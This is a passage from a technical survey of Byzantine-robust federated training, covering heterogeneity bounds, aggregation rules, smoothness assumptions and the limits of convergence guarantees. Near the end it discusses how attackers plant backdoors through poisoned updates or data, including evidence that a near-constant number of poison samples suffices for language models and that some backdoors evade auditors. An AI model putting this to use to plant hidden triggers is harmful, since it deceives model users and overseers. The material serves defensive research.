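Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved a bound of the same order for B = 0. The table shows the factor that multiplies G², leaving out the ¼, when two of 20 workers are Byzantine.

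| B² | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.7% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 1 | 11.1% |
| 7.9 | 10 | 10.1% |
| 8 | unbounded | 10% |

The factor rises eightfold between B² = 0 and B² = 7, and then another tenfold between 7 and 7.9. Close to the breakdown point, a small error in B therefore changes the bound greatly.

A guarantee requires a Byzantine fraction below the breakdown point, but that may not be enough. The exact-gradient theorem requires κB² < 1, which matches the breakdown point only if the rule's κ equals the lower limit f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues know of no such rule. For the trimmed mean with two Byzantine workers out of 20, the theorem requires B² to be below about 1.2. If B² is between 1.2 and 8, neither the guarantee for the trimmed mean nor the impossibility result applies.

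The impossibility result also concerns only the worst problem with given constants, so a particular network with a large B might still train well under attack. The result requires G > 0, because the two minima in the proof coincide when G = 0. The limit can still be severe. If ten honest workers have perpendicular gradients and B² has to be 9, the breakdown point is 1/11, which is reached by adding a single Byzantine worker.

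### How B depends on the model

Allouah and colleagues also give constants that are sufficient for a class of learning problems. If every honest worker's loss is convex, and F is smooth and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, then the (G, B) condition holds with

G² = (2/h) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(θ*)‖² and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1

where θ* is the minimum of F and L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest worker's loss. The ratio L_max/μ roughly compares the steepest curvature of the losses with the gentlest. If it is 10, B² is 19 and the breakdown point is 1/21, or 4.8%. One Byzantine worker out of 20 is already too many for a guarantee that relies on this B. If the ratio is 100, the breakdown point is 0.5%.

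Actual aggregation rules need even more honest workers. Allouah and colleagues' error bound for these problems requires κ to be at most 1/(3L_max/μ − 1), which is 1/29 when L_max/μ is 10. With one Byzantine worker, the trimmed mean's proven κ is that small only if there are at least 177 workers in total.

However, the formula overestimates B, sometimes by a lot. In the two-worker regression, L_max is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3 and a breakdown point of 20%, although B² = 1 is enough and gives 33%. If all workers hold identical data, B is zero, yet the formula still gives B² = 19 when L_max/μ is 10. A large estimate can therefore come from the shape of the loss alone.

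The formula is not a valid upper estimate of B for a deep network, because a network with hidden layers generally has a non-convex loss that need not satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. An engineer has to measure B instead.

### Estimates from training

Allouah and colleagues estimated both constants for logistic regression on MNIST, where each of ten honest workers held only one digit. They first trained the model without Byzantine workers to find θ*. They then chose a distant point, with every parameter equal to 10,000, and computed the honest workers' gradients at 101 evenly spaced points on the line between the two. They used the largest spread at any of these points to estimate the uniform bound. For the (G, B) condition, they tried 100 values of B², calculated the G each required, and kept the pair with the lowest error bound. The error bound from the uniform condition was extremely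 large in comparison.

These estimates can be too low, because a single line covers almost none of the parameter space and training does not follow it. The search also cannot show that B is too large for the assumed number of attackers. It tries only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, where the breakdown point lies, and for any of these values, a large enough G satisfies the inequality at all 101 points.

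The same model provides indirect evidence about B. Allouah and colleagues added one to nine Byzantine workers, which sent their gradients with the sign reversed. With all four aggregation rules they tried, training failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, which happened when the number rose from three of 13 to four of 14. This would match the theorem if B² were between 1.5 and 2.3. They regard the result as support for their breakdown point, but they did not compare it with a separately measured B. Training may also have failed because the rules' κ was too large, in which case a better method could have succeeded.

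The test on least-squares regression is more direct because μ and L can be calculated exactly. Allouah and colleagues gave each honest worker a single point from a small public dataset. With seven honest workers and three Byzantine ones, training converged under four different attacks, even though a least-squares problem may have no finite uniform G. In a second test with 20 honest workers, the error bound followed the shape of the measured errors on a logarithmic scale. But when more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it was of no practical use.

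In their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues measured B² on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST with the geometric median as the aggregator. They widened the network by multiplying the number of channels and units. Wider networks had a smaller B², and their training loss fell faster despite the Byzantine workers.

They explain this by over-parameterisation. A large enough network can fit every worker's data at the same parameter values, where all the workers' gradients are zero. If the spread also stays below B²‖∇F‖² everywhere else, G is zero and the error floor disappears. They prove convergence to a zero gradient in this case, provided that

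B² < 1/(60cδ)

where δ is the Byzantine fraction and c a constant of the aggregation rule. Even if c were 1, B² would have to be below 1/6 with 10% Byzantine workers. The impossibility result for that fraction begins only at 8, so the constant 60 probably reflects a loose proof.

The measurement supports the direction of the effect, but B² may fall and still be far above a theorem's limit. The measurement also comes from one family of small networks on an easy dataset. G = 0 is harder to justify for a language model, because the same opening words may continue differently in different workers' texts, and then no parameter values can fit all of them perfectly. B is also harder to measure during an attack, because some of the received gradients are false.

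### Mixing vectors before aggregation

A server cannot change the workers' data, but it can combine their vectors before it applies a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the vectors, averages them in groups of s and passes these averages to the rule. In the random-sign example above, with many workers and s = 2, about half of the pairs average to 0, a quarter to +1 and a quarter to −1, so the median becomes 0, the true mean.

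Bucketing in groups of s reduces the expected squared distance between honest vectors by a factor of s. But one false vector corrupts its group's average, so the Byzantine share can rise by the same factor. If 20% of workers are Byzantine, groups of two can raise the share to 40%, and groups of three to 60%, which is more than any aggregation rule can tolerate.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing against an attack they call "mimic", in which all Byzantine workers copy the vectors of one honest worker. The copies are as plausible as the originals and do harm only by giving that worker's data too much weight. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, when the honest workers held different digits.

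| Rule | Without bucketing | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |

All the robust rules did worse than plain averaging. When all the workers' data came from the same distribution, every rule stayed above 90% under the same attack.

In another experiment, a few Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels, and Krum chose one of their vectors in almost every round. This was probably because these workers had access to the whole dataset, so their vectors resembled one another, while each honest worker's vector reflected only its own few digits. With bucketing, Krum chose much more evenly among the workers.

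Nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, works without shuffling. In the first five-worker example, the honest vectors (2, 2), (0, 3), (1, 4) and (5, 3) are one another's nearest neighbours, so the server replaces each of them with their mean, (2, 3). The median of the mixed vectors is then (2, 3), whereas without mixing it was (1, 3).

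In the second example, where the honest workers disagreed ten times as much, mixing makes the median worse. The false vector (−18, −27) is now among the four nearest vectors for at least two honest workers, and the median of the mixed vectors is (−10.5, −4.5). This points away from the honest mean, and further away than the median without mixing, (−8, 3). Mixing can improve κ because it changes how the server treats a given spread, but it doesn't change G or B.

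The proven improvement in κ also requires Byzantine workers to be rare. For the coordinate-wise median with one Byzantine worker out of 100, the bound falls from 4.1 to 0.41. With two out of 20, it rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4. In experiments, gains also appear when Byzantine workers are more common. *Fixing by Mixing* also tested bucketing and three other rules in the MNIST experiment described earlier, with 4 Byzantine workers out of 17. The table gives the lowest accuracy over five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98%.

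| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse here. If a server averages 17 vectors in pairs, it gets nine groups, and four Byzantine workers can corrupt four of them, close to half. On CIFAR-10, two Byzantine workers out of 17 kept bucketing with either median near 10% accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, while nearest-neighbour mixing did much better.

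Bucketing looked considerably better in its original experiments. One difference is that those experiments fixed the strength of the "A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires" attacks in advance, whereas the later comparison used versions optimised to do as much damage as possible. The stronger attacks are the more relevant test of a guarantee against arbitrary behaviour.

### Random batches, and separate models for each worker

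Earlier theorems that allowed random batches assumed the uniform bound G, and those that used the full (G, B) condition assumed exact gradients. Ruan and colleagues cover random batches under the full (G, B) condition. This is difficult because heterogeneity under that condition depends on the current gradient, and therefore on the trajectory, which the noise from random batches also changes.

With momentum, only the heterogeneity part of their error floor remains, κG²/(1 − κB²), and its size depends heavily on the aggregation rule. For two Byzantine workers out of 20 and B² = 1, the factor in front of G² is 5.4 with the trimmed mean's proven κ and 0.14 with the lowest κ that any rule could have. A loose κ therefore raises the error floor much more when workers' data differ, because κ appears in the denominator too.

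*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the floor by giving up the goal of a single model for all workers. The workers share the layers that turn an input into features, but each has its own final linear layer, called a head. In every round, each worker fits its head to its own data and then sends a gradient for the shared layers only. The server aggregates these gradients with a robust rule and worker momentum.

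If the workers' data differ only in ways that the heads can account for, the remaining disagreement comes from errors in the shared layers, label noise and random batches. The error bound of Toso and colleagues has no permanent term for heterogeneity. One part of the bound falls as 1/√T over T rounds, and the rest shrinks as each worker uses more examples per round.

Their assumptions replace G and B with other conditions that are also hard to check. A single set of shared layers, with a suitable head for each worker, must describe every honest worker's data exactly, apart from random label noise. The features must be bounded and varied enough to determine each head, and κ must be small. The analysis also assumes that workers solve for their heads exactly in every round and use fresh data for each of the two steps. If two hospitals' scans need different features, and not just different final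 layers, the workers' gradients for the shared layers will continue to differ.

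## Smoothness of the loss

Smoothness describes how much the gradient changes as training changes the parameters, whereas noise and heterogeneity describe how much honest gradients differ at the same parameters. The smoothness constant L does not appear in the error floor, but convergence proofs use it for every round of training. Many deep networks have no finite L that holds for all parameter values.

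### What L does in a convergence proof

If the loss F is L-smooth, then after a move from θ to θ′

F(θ′) ≤ F(θ) + ⟨∇F(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + (L/2)·‖θ′ − θ‖²

The first two terms on the right predict the new loss from the current slope, and the third limits the error of that prediction. Suppose the server's update equals the true gradient plus an error e, which contains both noise and the influence of the Byzantine workers. For any learning rate γ up to 1/L, the inequality then gives

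F(θ′) ≤ F(θ) − (γ/2)·‖∇F(θ)‖² + (γ/2)·‖e‖²

When the loss is smooth, the error e in one step adds at most γ‖e‖²/2 to the loss. The aggregation rule limits the size of e, so it also limits this increase.

The restriction on γ matters even when every worker is honest. On the loss ½Lθ², a gradient step multiplies θ by 1 − γL, so θ grows without limit once γ exceeds 2/L. Theorems about robust training often require a smaller learning rate. For example, the momentum setting of Karimireddy and colleagues, 1 − β = 8Lγ, requires γ to be at most 1/(8L). An engineer who sets γ from an estimate of L will train more slowly than necessary if the estimate is too high and lose the guarantee if it is too low.

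Most of the theory still assumes L-smoothness. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) compare seven Byzantine-robust methods, including their own, in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*. They list L-smoothness as an assumption for six methods and bounded gradients for the seventh.

### A loss without a global L

The function f(x) = x⁴ has curvature 12x², which grows without limit, so no single L bounds it for every x. For x between −9 and 9, however, L = 972 is enough, and a learning rate of 0.001 is below 1/972. A theorem about L-smooth losses therefore applies as long as x stays in that range.

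Gradient descent with this learning rate replaces x with x(1 − 0.004x²). This moves x further from zero when x² is above 500, or |x| is above about 22.4. A run that starts at 22 goes to −20.6, 14.3 and 2.6, then approaches zero. A run that starts at 23 goes to −25.7, 42, −254 and about 65,200.

Under plain averaging, one Byzantine worker can move x beyond 22.4 in a single round. Moving x from 2 to 22.4 in one round takes an error of about 20,000 in the server's update, while the true gradient at x = 2 is 32. A robust rule excludes an error that large if the honest workers roughly agree.

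Byzantine workers could also push x outwards slowly if the honest workers' data differ too much for the rule to keep the update pointing the right way. Suppose the server's update in each round points the wrong way and is half as long as the true gradient. Starting from 2, x then passes 22.4 after about 65 rounds, and from that point training diverges even if the attack stops. A guarantee proved for the range from −9 to 9 does not cover this run unless the proof also shows that x cannot leave the range.

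### Letting the bound grow with the gradient

In 2019 Jingzhao Zhang, Tianxing He, Suvrit Sra and Ali Jadbabaie proposed a weaker condition, (L₀, L₁)-smoothness. They had observed that the curvature along a training run often grows in proportion to the length of the gradient. For a loss with second derivatives, the condition is

largest curvature at θ ≤ L₀ + L₁·‖∇F(θ)‖

When L₁ = 0, (L₀, L₁)-smoothness is ordinary L-smoothness. The function x⁴ is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if 12x² ≤ L₀ + 4L₁|x|³ for every x. If L₁ = 1, the difference 12x² − 4|x|³ is largest at |x| = 2, where it equals 16, so the condition holds with L₀ = 16. It also holds with L₁ = 0.1 and L₀ = 1,600.

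Under this condition, a long gradient may come with high curvature, so the step must not grow in proportion to the gradient. One solution is to clip the gradient to a maximum length c. For training without Byzantine workers, *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) proves convergence with learning rates up to 1/(9(L₀ + L₁c)), which is about 0.004 for x⁴ with c = 10. An operator needs to know L₀ and L₁ to calculate this limit. The other solution is to divide the gradient by its length, so that every step has the same length. With steps of 0.1, a run on x⁴ that starts at 23 gets close to zero in 230 rounds, while plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 diverges from the same starting point.

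### Kinks, weights and depth

Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and so have a kink at z = 0. Take a network with one weight w and the loss ½(max(0, w) − 1)². Its gradient is 0 for negative w and w − 1 for positive w, so it jumps from 0 to −1 at w = 0. Between w = −0.001 and w = 0.001 the gradient changes by about 1, so L must be at least about 500. The required L grows without limit as the two points move closer to the kink, so no finite L works. (L₀, L₁)-smoothness fails here too, because it allows L to grow only with the length of the gradient, which is at most about 1 near the kink.

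In practice, kinks may matter less than this suggests. A real loss averages over many examples whose kinks lie at different parameter values, so each kink changes the gradient only slightly. The average can look smooth over the distance of a typical step. Some architectures also use smooth activation functions, which have no kinks.

Even when the loss has no kinks, multiplying weights can make its curvature unbounded. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Wherever ab = 1, the gradient is zero and the largest curvature is a² + b². At a = 100 and b = 0.01 this is about 10,000, although the network computes the same function as at a = b = 1. Because the gradient is zero, L₀ alone must bound the curvature, and no finite L₀ can do that at every such point. So for multi-layer networks, both smoothness conditions are plausible only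 within the region of weights that training reaches.

Depth can amplify the effect, but whether it raises curvature depends on the size of the weights. If a chain of D weights, all equal to w, fits its target exactly on an input of 1, the largest curvature of its loss is D·w^(2D−2). For w = 1.1, this is 30 with 8 layers, 279 with 16 and about 11,800 with 32. Between 8 and 32 layers, the curvature rises from 8 to 32 for w = 1 and falls from 1.8 to 0.05 for w = 0.9.

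Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) derive a similar product bound for transformers in *Taming Curvature*. They acknowledge that an upper bound cannot prove that curvature rises with depth, because residual connections and normalisation may keep it low. They therefore measured curvature in language models with 8, 16 and 32 layers (640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters). In the 8-layer model, curvature stayed low and stable, and training proceeded normally. In the two deeper models, curvature rose sharply while the learning rate was increasing, and training diverged.

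The peak learning rate in that comparison was 0.008, twenty times the value that Ramasinghe and colleagues describe as common for this type of model. The divergence therefore does not show that deep transformers fail under ordinary settings. They also trained a 16-layer model stably at the same rate by keeping half its layers inactive until the learning rate had peaked.

### Curvature that depends on the learning rate

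Theorems treat L as a fixed property of the loss, from which the engineer derives the learning rate γ. In deep networks, the learning rate also affects the curvature. When every gradient uses the whole dataset, the largest curvature often falls briefly, then rises to about 2/γ and stays there. Cohen and colleagues documented this pattern in 2021 and named it the edge of stability. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes how training then stabilises itself instead of diverging, while the curvature oscillates around the threshold. The threshold is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 for a learning rate of 0.001.

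A short calculation partly explains the value 2/γ. Suppose the parameters alternate between two points. If g is the gradient at the first point, the step to the second is d = −γg. The step back is −d, so the gradient at the second point is −g. Over the step d, the gradient changes by −2g = (2/γ)d, so the average curvature along the step is exactly 2/γ. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves that this average is close to 2/γ if the parameters nearly return after two steps.

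The same happens on x⁴ with γ = 0.001 if x starts at exactly √500, because x then alternates between about 22.36 and −22.36 forever. The average curvature along each step is 2,000, although the curvature at both ends is 6,000. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap for a toy transformer that predicted sequences of 12 symbols. In every run, the curvature along the step was within 0.2% of 2/γ, while the largest curvature in any direction was higher. A convergence proof depends only on how the gradient changes along the steps that training takes, so the largest curvature can overstate the L that the proof requires.

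The edge of stability makes it hard to choose a learning rate from a measured L. Suppose L is 50 at the start of training and γ is set to 0.0025, following the condition γ ≤ 1/(8L). The curvature may then rise to 2/γ = 800, where the same condition requires γ ≤ 1/6,400. At that learning rate the curvature could rise to 12,800, and each further correction would raise the possible curvature another 16-fold.

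Curvature need not keep rising indefinitely. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises only if the level at which it would stabilise is above its initial level and the learning rate permits the increase. The loss usually keeps falling over many rounds at the edge of stability, so training does not fail just because the learning rate breaks the theorem's condition.

The threshold 2/γ applies to gradient descent on the whole dataset, whereas robust training usually uses random batches and momentum. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that with random batches, stability depends on how curvature varies between batches. *The Road Taken* (2026) finds systematic deviations from the simple threshold across families of optimisers, partly because an optimiser does not always move in the direction of greatest curvature.

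### Measurements on transformers

Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. The relevant curvature for this optimiser is that of the rescaled loss, and its threshold is higher. Without weight decay the threshold is

(2/γ)·(1 + β)/(1 − β)

or 38/γ for β = 0.9. In these runs, the rescaled curvature fell while the learning rate was rising, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate fell.

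Kalra and colleagues also analysed saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, a public language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. For each version, they measured curvature as 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. This measure dropped quickly at first and then rose through the rest of training, as they expected from the falling learning rate. A fixed L for this run would have to be at least as large as the high curvature at the end. Under a theorem that uses a single learning rate based on that L, steps would be very short from the first round.

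This measure can underestimate L because it captures curvature only along the direction of the update. For plain gradient descent on a roughly quadratic loss, the measure is a weighted average of the curvatures in different directions, so it cannot exceed the largest one.

Curvature can also be high at the very start of training. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) estimated it for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a small GPT model on Shakespeare's text. The estimates could be extremely large at first and fell along with the loss. Both runs may have covered only this early drop, which could explain why they seem to conflict with the later rise in OLMo-2. The GPT run had only 600 steps, and both runs used a learning rate of 0.0001.

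The evidence for (L₀, L₁)-smoothness in transformers depends on how one measures length. *Gluon* (2025) tested the condition on a GPT model with 124 million parameters, dividing the change in each layer's gradient by the change in its parameters. The formula L₀ + L₁‖∇F‖ closely matched these ratios. For the embedding layer, the fitted values were about 0 for L₀ and 1.3 for L₁. However, the paper measured length differently for each type of layer, whereas theorems about robust aggregation generally use Euclidean length over all parameters. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) found a worse fit with Euclidean length, even after excluding the first measurement, which could have distorted the result.

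*Gluon* compared gradients from different batches, so noise could have affected its estimates. *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness* (2025) repeated the test with full-batch gradients, also using layer-specific lengths, and again found close agreement. But a curve that fits the measurements well can still lie below some of them, and the theorem needs an upper bound at every step.

The edge of stability also limits how much (L₀, L₁)-smoothness can reduce the theory's dependence on the learning rate. If the curvature is near 2/γ at a point where the gradient is small, L₀ must be close to 2/γ. These measurements all come from training without Byzantine workers, and an attack could move training into regions with different curvature.

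### Normalised momentum with Byzantine workers

Bolatov and colleagues describe their analysis as the first of Byzantine-robust training under (L₀, L₁)-smoothness. As in the method of Yang and colleagues, the server divides the aggregated momentum v by its length:

θ ← θ − γ·v/‖v‖

Yang and colleagues had assumed L-smooth losses and identically distributed data.

In one round, the loss falls by at least γ(‖∇F‖ − 2‖v − ∇F‖), less terms of order γ². The proof therefore guarantees progress only while the gradient is more than twice as long as the error in v. After K rounds, the smallest expected gradient norm is at most a term of order K^(−1/4) plus

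4κζ

where ζ is the uniform heterogeneity bound, called G above. The rate K^(−1/4) is the same as in theorems that assume L-smoothness, whose bounds on the *squared* norm fall like K^(−1/2).

Here the coefficient κ relates the error to the average distance of honest vectors from their mean, rather than the squared error to the average squared distance. For the geometric median, Bolatov and colleagues prove κ = 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With 3 Byzantine workers out of 20, κ is 2.43 and the floor is 9.7ζ, twice the floor in Allouah and colleagues' theorem for exact gradients.

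For the coordinate-wise median, their κ has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. Their MNIST network has about 109,000 parameters, which makes κ about 800 and the floor about 3,200ζ. These values are large mostly because of how they prove the bound. The squared coefficient given earlier for the same rule implies that κ is at most 2(1 + f/(n − 2f))·√(n − f), which is about 10 here and does not depend on d.

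Their theorem uses the momentum coefficient β = 1 − 1/√(K + 1) and the step length γ = γ₀/(K + 1)^(3/4), where

γ₀ ≤ 1/(11.3·L₁·√(1 + 2κ))

The operator therefore needs L₁, κ and the number of rounds, but not L₀, σ or ζ, though those last three still affect the error bound.

The steps prescribed by the theorem can be very short. Bolatov and colleagues tested the method on ‖x‖⁴ in ten dimensions, starting at a distance of 3.16 from the minimum and training for 3,000 rounds. With L₁ = 1 and κ = 2.43, the theorem would allow steps of 0.00009, so the whole run could cover a distance of only 0.27. The first term of the bound would be about 610, whereas the gradient at the start has length 126. A smaller L₁ permits longer steps but requires a larger L₀, which also increases the bound. In their experiments, they instead used a constant β of 0.9 and a learning rate that fell as 1/√k in round k, tuned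 separately for each combination of attack and rule.

The theorem still assumes bounded variance and uniformly bounded heterogeneity, so it inherits the weaknesses of both assumptions. Suppose half of the honest workers have the loss x⁴ and the other half have 3x⁴. Each worker's gradient then differs from the average by 4|x|³, which no finite ζ can bound for all x. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this case, even though it allows curvature to grow without limit. The (G, B) condition would cover it with G = 0 and B = ½.

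In the test on ‖x‖⁴, the workers' gradients differed only by small fixed shifts, so a finite ζ existed by design. The final gradient norm was about 7 × 10⁻⁶ with normalisation and 13 to 14 × 10⁻⁶ with ordinary momentum at a constant learning rate. The shifts correspond to a ζ of about 0.1, so the theorem's floor was roughly 1, more than 100,000 times the norm measured with normalisation. The test did not reproduce the danger described above because plain gradient descent from that starting point is stable at any learning rate below 0.05.

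On MNIST, 3 of 20 workers were Byzantine and each worker held images of only a few digits. When the Byzantine workers reversed the sign of their gradients, the normalised method reached 86.0–86.1% accuracy. Ordinary momentum reached 81.8% with a falling learning rate and 76.5–78.8% with a constant one. Under two other attacks, all the methods reached 88–96%, and normalisation gave no consistent advantage.

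Bolatov and colleagues also trained a GPT model with about 400,000 parameters to predict Shakespeare's text character by character, again with 3 of 20 workers Byzantine. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, started above 60. The normalised method reached 10.1 to 10.7 across three attacks and three aggregation rules, while all the methods ended between about 10 and 12. They did not measure L₀ or L₁ on either network, so the gains may come from limiting the length of each step, whether or not the loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth.

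## Does an assumption that cannot be verified undermine the guarantee?

Some of these assumptions fail outright for deep networks, and others hold only with constants that nobody knows in advance. This suggests an argument that the guarantees are weak:

1. A convergence theorem guarantees a small gradient only if its assumptions hold.
2. The constants in these assumptions (σ, G, B and L) depend on the data, the model and the trajectory.
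3. For a deep network, nobody can derive these constants before training.
4. So before training, nobody knows whether the theorem applies, or how small a gradient it guarantees.

Researchers who prove such theorems would accept the first two steps. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) study training without a trusted server. They assume that L and σ hold at every parameter value, and they measure heterogeneity by K, the largest difference between two honest workers' gradients anywhere in parameter space. They call only their bound on the loss at the starting point "computable". The designer chooses that point, and input data such as pixel values usually have a fixed range. Nothing comparable limits the gradients at points that training has not yet reached.

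The guarantee holds if the constants are small enough, even if nobody can verify that they are. But an engineer deciding whether to let strangers contribute to a model needs to know beforehand whether it holds.

### Linear regression and a network with two weights

The third step does not hold for every model. Linear regression with m examples has the loss ‖Xθ − y‖²/(2m), where each row of the matrix X is one example. Between two points θ and θ′ the gradient changes by (XᵀX/m)(θ − θ′), so L is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/m. For the two examples (3, 0) and (0, 1), this matrix has 4.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so anyone with the data can calculate before training that L is 4.5. The noise grows with θ, but the data still give a formula for it at every θ, and hence a bound for any chosen region.

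The network with two multiplied weights from the discussion of smoothness, here called u and v, has loss ½(uv − y)² on the input 1. If y is 0 for half of the examples and 2 for the other half, the best output is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both produce this output. They compute the same function, so they have the same loss on every example.

The gradient for one example is (uv − y)·(v, u). Wherever uv = 1, the gradient variance is u² + v², which is also the largest curvature. Both are 2 at the first pair of weights and about 100 at the second. Knowing all the data and the exact function the network will learn is not enough to determine whether L should be 2 or 100.

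The two points respond very differently to a single gradient step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an example with y = 0, the weights (1, 1) move to (0.9, 0.9), and the output falls from 1 to 0.81. The weights (10, 0.1) move to (9.99, −0.9), and the output falls from 1 to −8.99. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) shows that two equivalent ReLU networks can likewise compute very different functions after one update. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proves that if a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a minimum with nonzero curvature, other weights give the same function with arbitrarily large curvature.

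The older variance-to-norm condition works better in this example because rescaling the weights without changing the output p leaves its ratio unchanged. The average gradient is (p − 1)·(v, u), so rescaling multiplies the gradient's length and the noise by the same factor. The ratio of noise to gradient length is 1/|p − 1| for any weights with that output. In larger networks, rescaling can affect some layers' gradients more than others, which changes the ratio too.

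### What opacity adds

Engineers can usually predict a device's behavior from a theory of how it works. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that this is impossible for large neural networks because nobody, not even future engineers or a superintelligence, could construct a theory of how billions of weights lead to the observed outcomes. If that is right, nobody will ever be able to derive σ or L from an account of what the parameters do.

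The argument about guarantees depends only on the much weaker claim that no current account provides them. Opacity is also only part of the obstacle. An engineer can compute a gradient without understanding what any weight does, and research on the edge of stability predicts curvature near 2/γ from the learning rate γ alone, at least for full-batch training without attackers. Opacity matters more after training, because a small gradient is little help in predicting what the model will do.

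Suppose a linear model has an input feature that is zero in every honest example, so the honest loss does not depend on that feature's weight. An attacker can set the weight to 100 without changing the honest loss or its gradient, but the model's output will change greatly whenever the feature is nonzero. This is a simple backdoor, and an auditor can find it by reading the list of weights. In a deep network, the response to a trigger may depend on many weights that also process ordinary inputs, so reading them may not reveal the backdoor.

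Robust aggregation blocks some backdoors. In the linear case, every honest worker sends 0 for the unused weight, so the coordinate-wise median does not change it. Krum returns one worker's whole vector, which might be a false one that resembles the honest vectors in every other coordinate. In general, κ limits the length of the error but not its direction.

The usual way of counting attackers may also be wrong for backdoors. Aggregation theorems bound the damage in terms of the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of a language model. A fixed number of examples becomes a smaller share as the training data grow, so a bound based on that share would improve even though the backdoor worked as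 well as before.

Some backdoors may be impossible to find. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that takes exponentially many queries to expose. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that an attacker who only poisons the training data, using an efficient procedure, cannot give a backdoor this cryptographic protection. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, so can anyone else with comparable examples. This result offers limited reassurance because defenders rarely have such examples, and a Byzantine worker can send any vector, including ones that no poisoned dataset would produce.

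### Success when the conditions fail

One objection to the argument is that the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Training under attack often goes reasonably well even when the variance-to-norm condition fails. Either the condition is too strict or the known attacks are too weak, and Guerraoui and colleagues call for stronger attacks.

Only the first explanation is reassuring, and it is hard to distinguish from the second by experiment. If a network classifies 10,000 random photographs correctly, an engineer can estimate its error on more photographs from the same source. Tests against five published attacks don't support a similar estimate, because those attacks are not a random sample of what an attacker will try, and an attacker who has read the same papers can choose a different one.

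Karimireddy and colleagues describe how "A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires" evaded the leading aggregation rules with small biases that added up over many rounds. A rule could pass every test of single-round damage and still fail against these attacks.

A proof can sometimes settle a question that experiments leave open. In experiments, Byzantine workers had repeatedly reduced accuracy on unseen data more than data poisoners, who follow the training procedure but corrupt their own data. Either Byzantine workers are more powerful, or the poisoning attacks in those experiments were too weak. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that Byzantine workers are more powerful when the loss is convex.

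Boudou and colleagues measure how much the loss on a new example can change when someone replaces one honest training example. This matters because a model that depends heavily on single examples may do badly on new data. Leaving out constant factors, f poisoners out of n workers add f/(n − f) to this sensitivity. If at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, they can add √(f/(n − 2f)). With 8 misbehaving workers out of 20, these terms are 0.67 and 1.41. Byzantine workers can see every message and change their behaviour abruptly when one honest example changes, whereas a poisoner has to choose its data before training starts. The paper has no comparable lower bound for when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

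### Only the points that training visits

The proofs use each constant only along the trajectory, so it may not matter that L and σ are unbounded elsewhere. In the two-weight network, a small gradient step changes u² and v² by almost the same amount. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) therefore keeps its weights equal and ends at (1, 1). The values L = 2 and σ² = 2 are enough for this run, although no finite bounds cover every point. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) supports a similar view of deeper networks without activation functions. Rescaling such a network can make its curvature arbitrarily high, but training tends towards minima where it is low.

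But Byzantine workers influence which points training visits. Suppose 17 workers train the two-weight network and the server uses the coordinate-wise median. Eight honest workers hold only the example y = 0, eight hold only y = 2, and one worker is Byzantine. At (1, 1), eight honest workers send the gradient (1, 1) and the other eight send (−1, −1). The median in each coordinate is therefore whatever value the Byzantine worker sends, as long as it is between −1 and 1.

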